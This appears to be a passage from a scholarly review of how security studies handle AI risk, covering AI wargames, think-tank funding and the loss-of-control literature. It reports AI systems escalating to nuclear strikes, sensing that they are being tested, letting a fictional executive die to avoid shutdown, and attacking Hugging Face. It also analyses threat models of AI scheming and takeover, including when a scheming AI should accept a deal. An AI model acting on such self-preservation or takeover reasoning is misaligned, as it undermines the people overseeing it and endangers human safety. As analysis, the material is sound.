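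| Share of games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is easy to misread because not every all-out war was deliberate. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme move to the top of the scale. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. More strikingly, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

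GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, mostly by holding back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out, when Gemini had predicted a conventional one.

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. Tecott's warning about wargames applies here too, because nobody in the game could die, while real leaders had cities to lose. The proper comparison is with people playing the same game, but the tournament had no human players. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, since every game produced a winner and a player who gave ground risked losing.

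The effect of deadlines is uncertain as well. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have changed GPT-5.2's play. The number of games is also small, and a player with an even chance of winning each game would lose four in a row one time in 16. All three models are now out of date.

Payne also relies heavily on the roughly 780,000 words the models wrote to explain their reasons. A model produces these explanations the same way it produces its moves, and they may not describe what led to the move. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Payne takes this as self-knowledge without self-control, but it could also be a sign that the text and the move had little to do with each other.

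A simulation like this can show that a behavior is possible, since that takes only one example, but a government can't use it to predict how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. A tester who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne has published his code, so other researchers can rerun the games with newer models or human players, and can run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

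### When technical authors borrow strategy

People who know AI well make the opposite mistake when they write about war. Critics at RAND thought MAIM reversed the logic of nuclear deterrence, and the post on outgrowing the rest of the world left out preventive attack. The report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, whose authors include a physician and a former astrophysics researcher, makes smaller mistakes. It introduces Jervis's 1976 book as an article, and it credits Garfinkel and Dafoe with their argument about scaling but cites Glaser and Kaufmann's article in the footnote. These errors don't affect the survey's results, but they suggest that the authors don't know this literature well.

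Most claims about AI and war need both a technical premise and a political one. Suppose an author has a 90% chance of being right about the technology and a 50% chance of being right about how governments will react. If the two are independent, the author has a 45% chance of being right about both, and so does a security scholar with the opposite strengths. If they wrote together and each handled the part they knew, their chance would be 81%.

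Putting the two kinds of expert in one volume is not enough to make them collaborate. The editors of the collection that includes Kreps, Brundage and Fearon wanted to bring the two groups closer together, but each contributor or pair wrote a separate chapter, and the editors didn't ask them to use the same definition of AGI. That may explain some of the difference between Kreps's dates and Brundage's.

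## Government demand, funders and independence

Perry World House and RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative jointly commissioned the collection that includes Kreps, Brundage and Fearon. The RAND initiative runs on RAND's own income and on donations. Kreps and colleagues list its donors, who include Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna donate), the philanthropic adviser Longview, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These donors have long worried about AI systems escaping human control.

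RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and the collection gives no reason to doubt it. Kreps argues for going faster, and Fearon sets aside the danger that worries these donors most, AI systems with aims of their own. But without the donors, RAND might not have started its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI or produced the collection.

Funders can change what a field studies without changing anyone's conclusions, because they choose the questions and their grants determine which specialists an institution can hire. Researchers who hope for another grant may leave things out. Officials can also decide who attends their meetings and who sees classified information.

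Funding can skew the balance of published work even when every author writes honestly. For example, 100 analysts might be evenly split on whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger. If a government pays for 40 reports on misuse and a foundation pays for ten on loss of control, readers will find four reports on misuse for each one on loss of control.

### Governments and arms companies

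The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* tracks funding from the US government, foreign governments and large defense companies to 50 leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, of which $1.4 billion went to RAND. RAND operates several federally funded research and development centers, which are privately run organizations that do long-term research for government agencies. Foreign governments gave more than $110 million. Defense companies gave $34.7 million, including $10.2 million to the Atlantic Council and $6.6 million to CNAS. The true totals are higher, because 18 of the think tanks disclosed almost nothing about their donors.

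A few donors commissioned research from think tanks or commented on drafts. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of whether it should join an agreement that restricts exports of missiles and drones. The UAE ambassador praised the study and said it was likely to push the debate in the right direction. The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of the smaller changes but kept her main argument.

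The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) adds figures for 2024, when 75 think tanks received over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors. The press release suggests this money might explain why so many of them backed the war with Iran. The earlier brief was more careful, stating that the data don't imply causation. Three of the pro-war think tanks named in the release disclose no donors, so the tracker can't show who influenced them. The Quincy Institute campaigns against a militarized foreign policy and chose which donors to track partly for that reason. It left out foundations, which matter a great deal in AI policy.

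The Pentagon also affects research by showing what it wants to buy. According to Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon has been spending tens of billions of dollars on new technologies, including AI. A Pentagon memo in January 2026 said that the risks of moving too slowly on AI outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The next month the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

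An analyst looking for a defense contract could easily conclude that a study of China's drones would be more welcome than a study of whether the Pentagon's own models can be trusted. That is an inference about incentives, and nobody has shown that the memo changed what think tanks study. The Pentagon also has reasons to care about misalignment, since commanders need weapons that do what they want.

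### The rise and fall of Minerva

University scholars depend less on sponsors, but some took Pentagon money too. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched the Minerva Research Initiative to fund unclassified social science on security. It usually spent $20–22 million a year. Gates promised academic freedom and said he wanted diverse views, including criticism of his department. Anthropologists objected that the Pentagon couldn't run a proper review of academic research and wanted a civilian agency to award the grants. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020), the Pentagon then shared one round of 18 grants with the National Science Foundation, but the two agencies worked too differently to continue.

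Gates's promise applied to scholars' conclusions, but the Pentagon still drew up the list of topics. In one call for proposals, it said it was "particularly interested" in projects that supported its 2022 National Defense Strategy.

The list seems to have influenced what researchers study. In a 2018 National Academies survey of grant holders, 76% of the 76 who answered said Minerva had greatly increased their opportunities to take their research in new directions on the topics it funded. This is good evidence that funding redirects research, even though grant holders have reason to speak well of a sponsor. Asked what made such research difficult, 12% mentioned criticism from colleagues over Pentagon funding and 5% mentioned lack of access to classified material.

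By 2023 the topics included AI, which featured in a $2 million round of six grants, according to Social Science Space's *Latest Defense Department Minerva Grants Look at AI, Misinformation, Climate* (2023). The Army was also paying for a study of how predictions about AI, from utopian to dystopian, influence defense policy, a question close to the one Mueller raised about beliefs and preventive attacks. The Pentagon canceled the study in 2025, according to one of its researchers, the philosopher Nicholas Evans, in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (2025).

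Applications for Minerva's last round were due on February 28, 2025, according to a Duke University notice. News of cuts came out two days later, as Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs* recounts. On March 7, the Pentagon (2025) announced that it was scrapping its whole social science portfolio, ending 91 studies. It expected to save more than $30 million in the first year, or about 0.02% of that year's research and testing budget, which *Defense Research Cut in Final FY25 Budget* (Zhang, 2025) puts at $141 billion.

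The Pentagon had also nearly closed Minerva in 2020. A social science association told Inside Higher Ed that the program was an easy target because Congress had never given it its own appropriation. Minerva's closure removed a source of funding for university security research and probably gave think tanks and private foundations more influence over which questions about AI get answered.

### Foundations and the fight over AI advisers

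In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose director, Remco Zwetsloot, had organized the 2018 bootcamp at Yale. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

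Its grants to research groups were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million, and CNAS received several grants, including one for Paul Scharre's work.

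The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought the network would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Raji added that licenses for advanced AI, which some of the network's experts supported, would protect the biggest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had close ties to one of these companies, Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in it, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, said fellows should not handle issues on which their funder wants particular policies.

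Zwetsloot answered that Horizon had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks and didn't direct them to particular offices. But a 2022 document from Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

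Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that many of its grantees didn't share its concerns, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller competitors. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to philanthropy. RAND replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

Fortune (2023) retold the story as covert influence. That was too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website, though a senator's staff might not have known who had originally paid for them. The reporting showed that the fellows had access, but neither side had evidence that they had changed the text of a bill. Both sides agreed that Congress and the agencies had too few technical staff.

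The case for influence is stronger with President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND played a key role in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which drew on further reporting by Politico. Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress, and demanded an account of RAND's role. RAND had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought the order was part of a campaign to censor Americans, a different complaint from Raji's about the same network.

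Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's methods to Eric Schmidt's. In *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center discussed reports that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while he had large investments in AI companies. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

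An investor might well like the paper's proposal to build more chips in the United States. But recommending MAIM's threats of sabotage would be an odd way to try to make AI companies more valuable.

### Evidence from nuclear policy

Nobody has measured how donors affect research on AI and security. The closest study is about nuclear weapons. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examines the donors of the highest-ranked foreign policy and defense think tanks in a University of Pennsylvania index, limited to the 45 that published enough information. It checks whether those donors include companies that help build or maintain nuclear weapons, or governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

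Fifty-eight percent of the think tanks listed money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. According to the study, every think tank in the sample took money from one or the other, but these percentages account for only about 93% of them, or 42 of the 45. The difference may come from the nine institutes that had formal ties to governments or belonged to them.

The researchers also interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who managed grants. (The Quincy Institute's brief incorrectly mentions "dozens" of interviews.) One analyst had resigned after a donor's pressure ended a research project. Such direct censorship was rare, though all but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said recipients knew they might lose future funding if they were "very disloyal". Egeland and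 Pelopidas thought a third effect, which they call *perspective filtering*, mattered most. Donors support people who already hold congenial views, so they don't need to change anyone's mind.

The study has serious limits as evidence about whether funding affects think tanks' conclusions. It counts every NATO member as an interested government, so a small grant from Canada's foreign ministry qualifies. Because nearly every think tank took such money, the researchers had no group without it for comparison. They also didn't test whether think tanks with more of it reached different conclusions. They found some interviewees through other interviewees and say the sample isn't representative. One analyst thought that having many donors increased intellectual freedom, while another thought it led to bland reports that offended nobody. Egeland and Pelopidas have their own position in this debate,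 since their research program refuses money from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons.

They cite a case from the 1980s, when NATO administrators agreed to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Scientists had not settled whether it would happen, so more research would have been valuable. But the danger came partly from NATO's own weapons, and the findings could have been politically awkward. A government rushing to adopt AI has a similar reason not to fund research on whether it could lose control of its own systems.

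### Which way the money pushes

Government funders favor work on rivalry and misuse, while some philanthropic funders favor work on loss of control. Government spends far more in total. RAND's two 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy equaled about 6% of what the US government paid it in an average year. But philanthropy plays a larger role in AI policy. The $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET is almost three times the five-year total that the Quincy Institute could trace from defense companies to the 50 think tanks it studied.

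These institutions have rules to protect their independence:

| Institution | Money relevant here | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | US government, foundations | Discloses funders, gives donors no say over findings, and refuses money from firms that mainly supply the Pentagon |
| CSET | Mostly Open Philanthropy | Chooses its own projects and recommendations |
| CNAS | Defense companies, foundations and others | Takes no institutional positions on policy |
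| Institute for Security and Technology | Future of Life Institute, for the 2026 survey | Makes authors solely responsible for their analysis |
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy, at least initially | Doesn't screen fellows for their beliefs or direct them to offices |

Most of these rules protect findings, but a sponsor can have its largest effect earlier, when someone decides what to ask. The Future of Life Institute funded the 2026 survey and was a partner in it, and the project aimed from the start to learn how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI. A defense company would probably have funded different questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still published several answers that a group campaigning on AI risk would not have chosen, including that most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1%.

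Funding is unlikely to be the main reason security scholars treat AI as a tool. Minerva awarded only 102 grants in its first decade, while the TRIP Project's list of IR scholars in the United States has about 6,000 names. Many professors with no sponsor write about AI in the same way because they learned the same theories. Grantees of the same foundation don't all agree, either. Some of the sharpest criticism of MAIM came from RAND, although RAND and the Center for AI Safety had both received funding from Open Philanthropy.

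A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and opinions, so a later difference between them would probably come from the grant. Readers who didn't know who had paid for each article could record its topic and whether it named misuse or loss of control as the greater danger. With about 90 articles in each group, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share that reached a given conclusion. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 45%, they would need about 160. They would also need the funders' scores for rejected applications, which foundations and agencies could release with the names removed.

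## How loss of control entered the literature after 2023

Security writers paid far more attention to loss of control in 2026 than in 2023. New subjects tend to reach peer-reviewed journals last, because articles often take a year or more to appear while they are reviewed and revised. Think tanks can publish a report within weeks, and policy magazines such as Foreign Affairs can be almost as quick.

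### The warnings of 2023

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein dates widespread anxiety about controlling AI to 2023. In March of that year, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It warned of serious risks from both deliberate misuse and unintended problems in controlling systems that don't follow human intent.

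The American and Chinese governments had endorsed a text about loss of control, but IR scholars were slower to take up the subject. Arsenault still thought in 2023 that AI could not act beyond its programmed instructions, and Hunter and Bowen treated general AI as science fiction. In Foreign Affairs that August, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued that AI threatened the position of states as the main actors in world politics, but the rivals they mainly had in mind were technology companies. The 2024 forum in International Studies Review mentioned AI researchers' fears of catastrophe but focused on war, law and strategy.

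### Five hard problems

RAND brought loss of control into strategic writing. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on five national security problems that AGI could pose. Mitre presented the problems to a Senate subcommittee the next month (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked the senators to imagine a lab announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers at the touch of a button.

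| Problem | What AGI might do | Existing theory that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that also destroys the victim's ability to hit back | First-strike stability |
| Systemic shifts | Change what wins wars, for instance by favoring those who search over those who hide | Adoption capacity |
| Empowered nonexperts | Teach amateurs the steps for making a dangerous weapon | Nonproliferation |
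| Artificial entities | Act on its own across computer networks, against its designers' intentions, and resist being switched off | None |
| Instability | Frighten states into arming or attacking while they race for it | Security dilemma, preventive war |

Mitre describes an artificial entity as "an independent actor on the global stage", language that IR scholars normally use for states and organizations. His footnotes show how little the field had to offer him on this idea. He cites Horowitz's book on the spread of military power when discussing adoption, but relies on testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, for the point about machines resisting shutdown.

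Mitre gives artificial entities one paragraph, as he does each of the other four problems, and recommends no policy for any of them. He offers the five as a checklist for judging whether the next National Defense Strategy has prepared for AGI. The checklist is modest but useful, because analysts who work from it have to consider that an intruder in the power grid may be an AI system acting for itself.

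The idea got little attention in RAND's next project with academics. Mitre and Predd helped edit the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, in which Fearon declined to take a view on artificial entities. The editors' introduction doesn't discuss such entities, and its section headed "The Problem of Control" is about how governments can control the AI race. The editors' summary of Brundage's chapter lists accidents, misuse and violent conflict but omits loss of control, which he had named as a separate crisis. The editors also explain that "stability" in the collection generally refers to conflict between states.

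### Think tanks in 2026

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a forum at the US Capitol. Its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants discussed warning signs and what the government could do about misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applied the intelligence community's warning methods to loss of control.

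*Off Target* (2026), a CNAS paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, went furthest and is entirely about misalignment. It begins by distinguishing misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Further development makes an unreliable targeting system more reliable, but it makes a system that has learned to pick the wrong targets better at finding them.

Such a fault can also stay hidden in testing. In one experiment, developers trained an AI agent on obstacle courses where the coin it was supposed to reach always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway. Until then, reaching the coin and going right had produced the same behavior. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its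 predecessor.

Withers and his coauthors think armed forces may face a worse version of this than companies do. War produces situations that nobody trained for, and an enemy works to create more of them. Developers usually try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, while soldiers and spies have to withhold information, deceive and sometimes kill. A model for military use would need to do these things only when authorized.

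This analysis changes the recommendations to include three that would make little sense if the only dangers were enemies and bugs. Agencies should run exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its own operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it. They should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so one company's model can check another's. They should avoid penalizing a developer because a model's written reasoning reveals bad intentions, since the developer might respond by training the model to hide them.

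The paper accepts that the Pentagon is in a hurry to adopt AI. It argues that trust will soon limit what commanders can do with AI more than the models' abilities will. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the paper, which fits the earlier pattern of philanthropists paying for work on loss of control.

Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book on the Vietnam War, wrote his article during the 2026 war with Iran. He describes a crisis of control with two parts. Criminals and terrorists may use AI to make chemical, biological or cyber weapons, and models themselves deceive people and try to evade control. He gives the two parts about equal attention, and discusses the models' behavior mostly through companies' own disclosures. In one test, many models let a fictional executive die in a server room after he threatened to shut them down.

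Goldstein expects Washington to be deadlocked for years, so he wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to agree on common tests and reporting rules and to pay for an independent research center. This is an unusual remedy for a security writer because it mostly leaves out states. His reason is the deadlock, though, and he would probably recommend the same thing if misuse were the only danger. The companies also compete fiercely, and Withers and his coauthors expect that competition to lead the companies to spend too little on alignment. Goldstein asks international security professionals to help because of what they know about weapons proliferation and cyberattacks.

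The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), published in May with funding from the Future of Life Institute, describes three views of AI: that it is a mirage, that it is a normal technology like electricity, and that it may become an autonomous power people can't control. The report relies mainly on the last two. Its section on AI as a threat actor takes up only about one of more than 60 pages, but that possibility also affects how the report analyzes risk.

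The federation uses a formula familiar to security planners, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat normally comes from an enemy, and vulnerability from one's own weaknesses. The federation points out that with a powerful AI system, weak oversight can create the threat. Better oversight can then lower both threat and vulnerability, which reduces risk more than lowering vulnerability alone. If threat is 0.4, vulnerability 0.5 and consequence 100, risk is 20. Halving only the vulnerability reduces risk to 10, but if the threat also halves, risk falls to 5.

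Most of the report's recommendations, such as better testing, technical staff for agencies and stronger cyber defense, would be sensible whichever view is right. The autonomous-power view adds a few more elements, including indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research. The most useful addition may be that policymakers should ask whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. Most theories in this field treat people as the relevant actor.

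*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS, appeared in August. It includes large-scale misalignment among five mechanisms for shifting power between the United States and China. That gives misalignment a prominent place, but it fits awkwardly in a study of relative power. A runaway system that wrecked only American networks would benefit China, while one that destroyed 40% of both economies would leave the balance between them the same.

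None of the study's nine recommendations mentions misalignment. The recommended diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of advanced models' abilities would help address it. The recommendation to prepare to steal Chinese AGI could make it worse, because a stolen system would come with any hidden faults it had.

Most of the advice in one CNAS paper follows from concern about misalignment, but almost none does in another that CNAS published five months later. Withers and his coauthors start by asking whether an army can trust its own AI, while Stokes starts by asking which country AGI will favor. A writer who starts from Stokes's question can take misalignment seriously and still have little to recommend about it.

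### A phrase with several meanings

Counting how often security writers mention loss of control would exaggerate how far they have addressed misaligned AI, because many writers use the phrase both for losing control to a rogue superintelligence and for the gradual displacement of people from decisions. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, lists these as separate risks.

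Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who discuss the subject at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a ministry loses control when a software failure stops it from paying pensions, even if the software has no goals of its own. The definition suits scholars who study organizations and their failures. But it is so broad that it does little to single out systems that might resist correction, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

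### After the summer's incidents

Security writers responded within days when AI models broke out of their tests in July and August 2026, but they disagreed about what kind of problem it was.

CNAS (2026) treated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as misalignment, and suggested that more might have gone undetected because OpenAI apparently didn't know about the attack until about a week later. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman (2026) drew a lesson about the United States and China, since an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open model had offered a defense. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) called for stronger federal oversight. A Lawfare article focused more on OpenAI's account, which presented the incident as something other than negligence or a badly configured test environment.

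By September, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about slowing down, general foreign policy institutes had also taken up loss of control. In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), the Atlantic Council asked its experts about the risk to the human race. Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

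Security writing changed after the incidents, at least in that more institutions discussed loss of control and did so more directly. The incidents don't fully explain the change, because the Institute for Security and Technology, CNAS and Goldstein had all written about loss of control earlier in the year, and the companies' own warnings came in between. Much of the new commentary also quickly returned to older concerns, especially China.

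### The journals

Peer-reviewed journals are harder to judge. One web search each for International Security and the Texas National Security Review found no article from 2024 to 2026 that treats misaligned AI as a cause of events in its own right. This is weak evidence, because a single search can easily miss an article and neither search covered Security Studies, the Journal of Strategic Studies or International Affairs. A firm answer would require checking every article on AI in all five journals over that period to see whether it gives the system aims of its own and whether its conclusions depend on them.

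Some journals outside that group have published on AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published in a Marine Corps University journal in February 2026, recalls that until recently practical strategists could laugh at AI futurists. It includes a scenario in which humanity falls back to the seventeenth century overnight and neither side is sure who won. *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy in December 2025, takes the opposite view, and its subtitle calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance.

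An article responding to the July incidents would have had little chance of passing peer review by December. Journals from 2027 and 2028 will better show how the field responded.

### Is AGI a distraction?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the best-known version of the distraction argument in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025). They argued that AGI has no agreed definition, so it is unclear what would count as winning a race to build it. Electricity took well over a century to get from Franklin's experiments to ordinary homes, and no country monopolized it. They expected AI to spread the same way and feared that Washington would pursue superintelligence while China put robots and ordinary AI to work. They wanted the government to train its staff, modernize its data and computers, and buy more AI it could use now.

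Their complaint is about lost adoption, not that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the dangers of military AI already in use, such as crews who trust a targeting system too much. They recommend training officials about automation bias, but as part of getting more AI into government.

Other skeptics doubt the idea of AGI itself. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says the intense excitement about AGI makes him suspicious, and notes that definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published by The Center Square and CNAS, praises the White House for leaving the term out of its AI plan.

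Horowitz and Kahn's description of the technology is badly out of date. They listed shallow reasoning among the persistent weaknesses of language models about a year before such models began solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Their point about adoption has held up much better, because even a highly capable model doesn't fix a ministry's records by itself. They cited industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production.

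There is less evidence that worry about AGI has slowed adoption. Horowitz and Kahn mention a July 2025 bill to create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon as a sign of Washington's fixation on AGI. Its sponsor was Senator Mike Rounds, who had chaired the hearing where Mitre testified. Congress has since required a senior committee on advanced AI, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy still called for an "AI-first" force.

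The objection that work on loss of control diverts effort from present dangers is stronger where the same few specialists must do both. A tester who spends a month looking for signs of scheming can't spend it on a targeting system that mistakes buses for launchers. Suppose the diversion lets through errors that do 2 units of harm, and the work would prevent 50 units of harm if an uncontrollable system appeared. The work is then worth doing if the chance of such a system is above 4%. Most of the experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the chance of losing control within ten years at 10% or more, though they may not have meant anything that harmful.

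The two kinds of work also overlap. A red team that pretends a model is working against its operators will also find some ordinary faults, and commanders are unlikely to give an AI system more authority until they have reason to trust it. If trust becomes the main limit on military AI, as Withers and his coauthors expect, the adoption that Horowitz and Kahn want will depend on alignment research.

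## Which methods carry over to misaligned AI

Security scholars who accept that AI systems could escape human control still have to decide how to study the problem. They have methods for analyzing threats and bargains, accidents in large organizations, and the warning signs of an attack. Whether these methods work on a misaligned AI system depends on what each one requires.

### Threats and deals

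To deter or bargain with a rival, a government has to know whom it is dealing with. The rival needs fairly stable aims and something to lose or gain, and both sides must be able to keep their promises. The Soviet Union met these conditions well enough, since its government could sign a treaty and its leaders did not want to lose their cities.

A misaligned AI system may not be a single party. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and copies on different companies' servers may have no contact with each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI systems could still act together. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money and protect each other. They could also fight something like a guerrilla war inside an existing state without forming a government.

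*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal approach in which AI agents would hold assets through entities called A-corps. The law could punish a misaligned A-corp by confiscating its assets or dissolving it. But a patient misaligned system could save its money until it was strong enough to turn on people. The paper replies that such a system would collect resources anyway, in less visible ways, and that A-corps that benefit from trade would have their own reason to stop rogue AIs. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about systems that expect to gain more from trade than from taking over.

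Aims are harder to check than identity. Intelligence services learn what a government wants from its speeches, budgets and history, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims, and further training may change them. Goldstein uses Fearon's theory of why bargains fail to argue that people and AI systems may disagree about who would win a fight, because AI abilities are hard to measure, and that systems growing stronger can't commit to keeping today's deal. He also argues that rivals limit their wars by respecting things both sides have, such as cities and borders, and that AI systems may have neither. One remedy he proposes is giving AI systems physical territory, but this would also give a misaligned system somewhere to work unobserved.

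*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AGI or strike first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting people who trusted it as by cooperating with them, conflict is the only equilibrium. Expecting an attack makes fighting more attractive to the AGI, so a threat to shut it down could start the fight that people wanted to avoid.

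Some researchers would bargain earlier, with weaker systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are not yet strong enough to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Buck Shlegeris (2025), one of its three authors, suggests in a summary, *Linkpost*, paying such systems to reveal themselves and cooperate, since they may have no better option. A system that could take over would probably refuse such a deal.

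Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a deal that people honor at 10, and a failed takeover at nothing. If it is sure that people will honor the deal, it should accept when its chance of taking over is below 10%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, the deal is worth 5, and it should accept only when its chance of taking over is below 5%. Its choice therefore depends heavily on whether people seem honest, and it may doubt a real offer because developers routinely test models in invented situations. Developers would also have to tell real confessions from false ones.

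*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that people can verifiably complete soon over long-term promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists ways to make an AI's commitments checkable, including tools for examining what happens inside a model. If these methods worked, they would also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make binding commitments could use that ability for extortion and brinkmanship.

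Even honest bargaining protects people only while they have something to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and an AI system dividing a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them to live as well as they did before. A system that doesn't care about people will leave them that much only if their help is worth more to it than the quarter it gives up. Once the system can produce 75% as much alone as it could with human help, no deal leaves both sides better off.

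People could also threaten to do damage. For this to work against a system that needs nothing from them, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it can produce, and the same attack destroys a smaller share as the system grows. Without that ability they might still get peace, but on bad terms, because people who would lose half their prosperity in a conflict have reason to accept a deal that takes 40% of it.

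Mohseni concludes that mutual need can't replace alignment. Mohseni's model is based on the assumption that AI will come to depend less on people. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, the bargain between people and AI could last. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because far more powerful systems would have little reason to bargain with people.

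Deterrence by denial carries over best because well-defended computers keep out an intruder regardless of its goals or its ability to keep promises.

### Accidents in organizations

Research on accidents relies on far fewer assumptions about the AI system. It examines the people who run a dangerous technology, and they can mismanage an AI system whatever its goals are.

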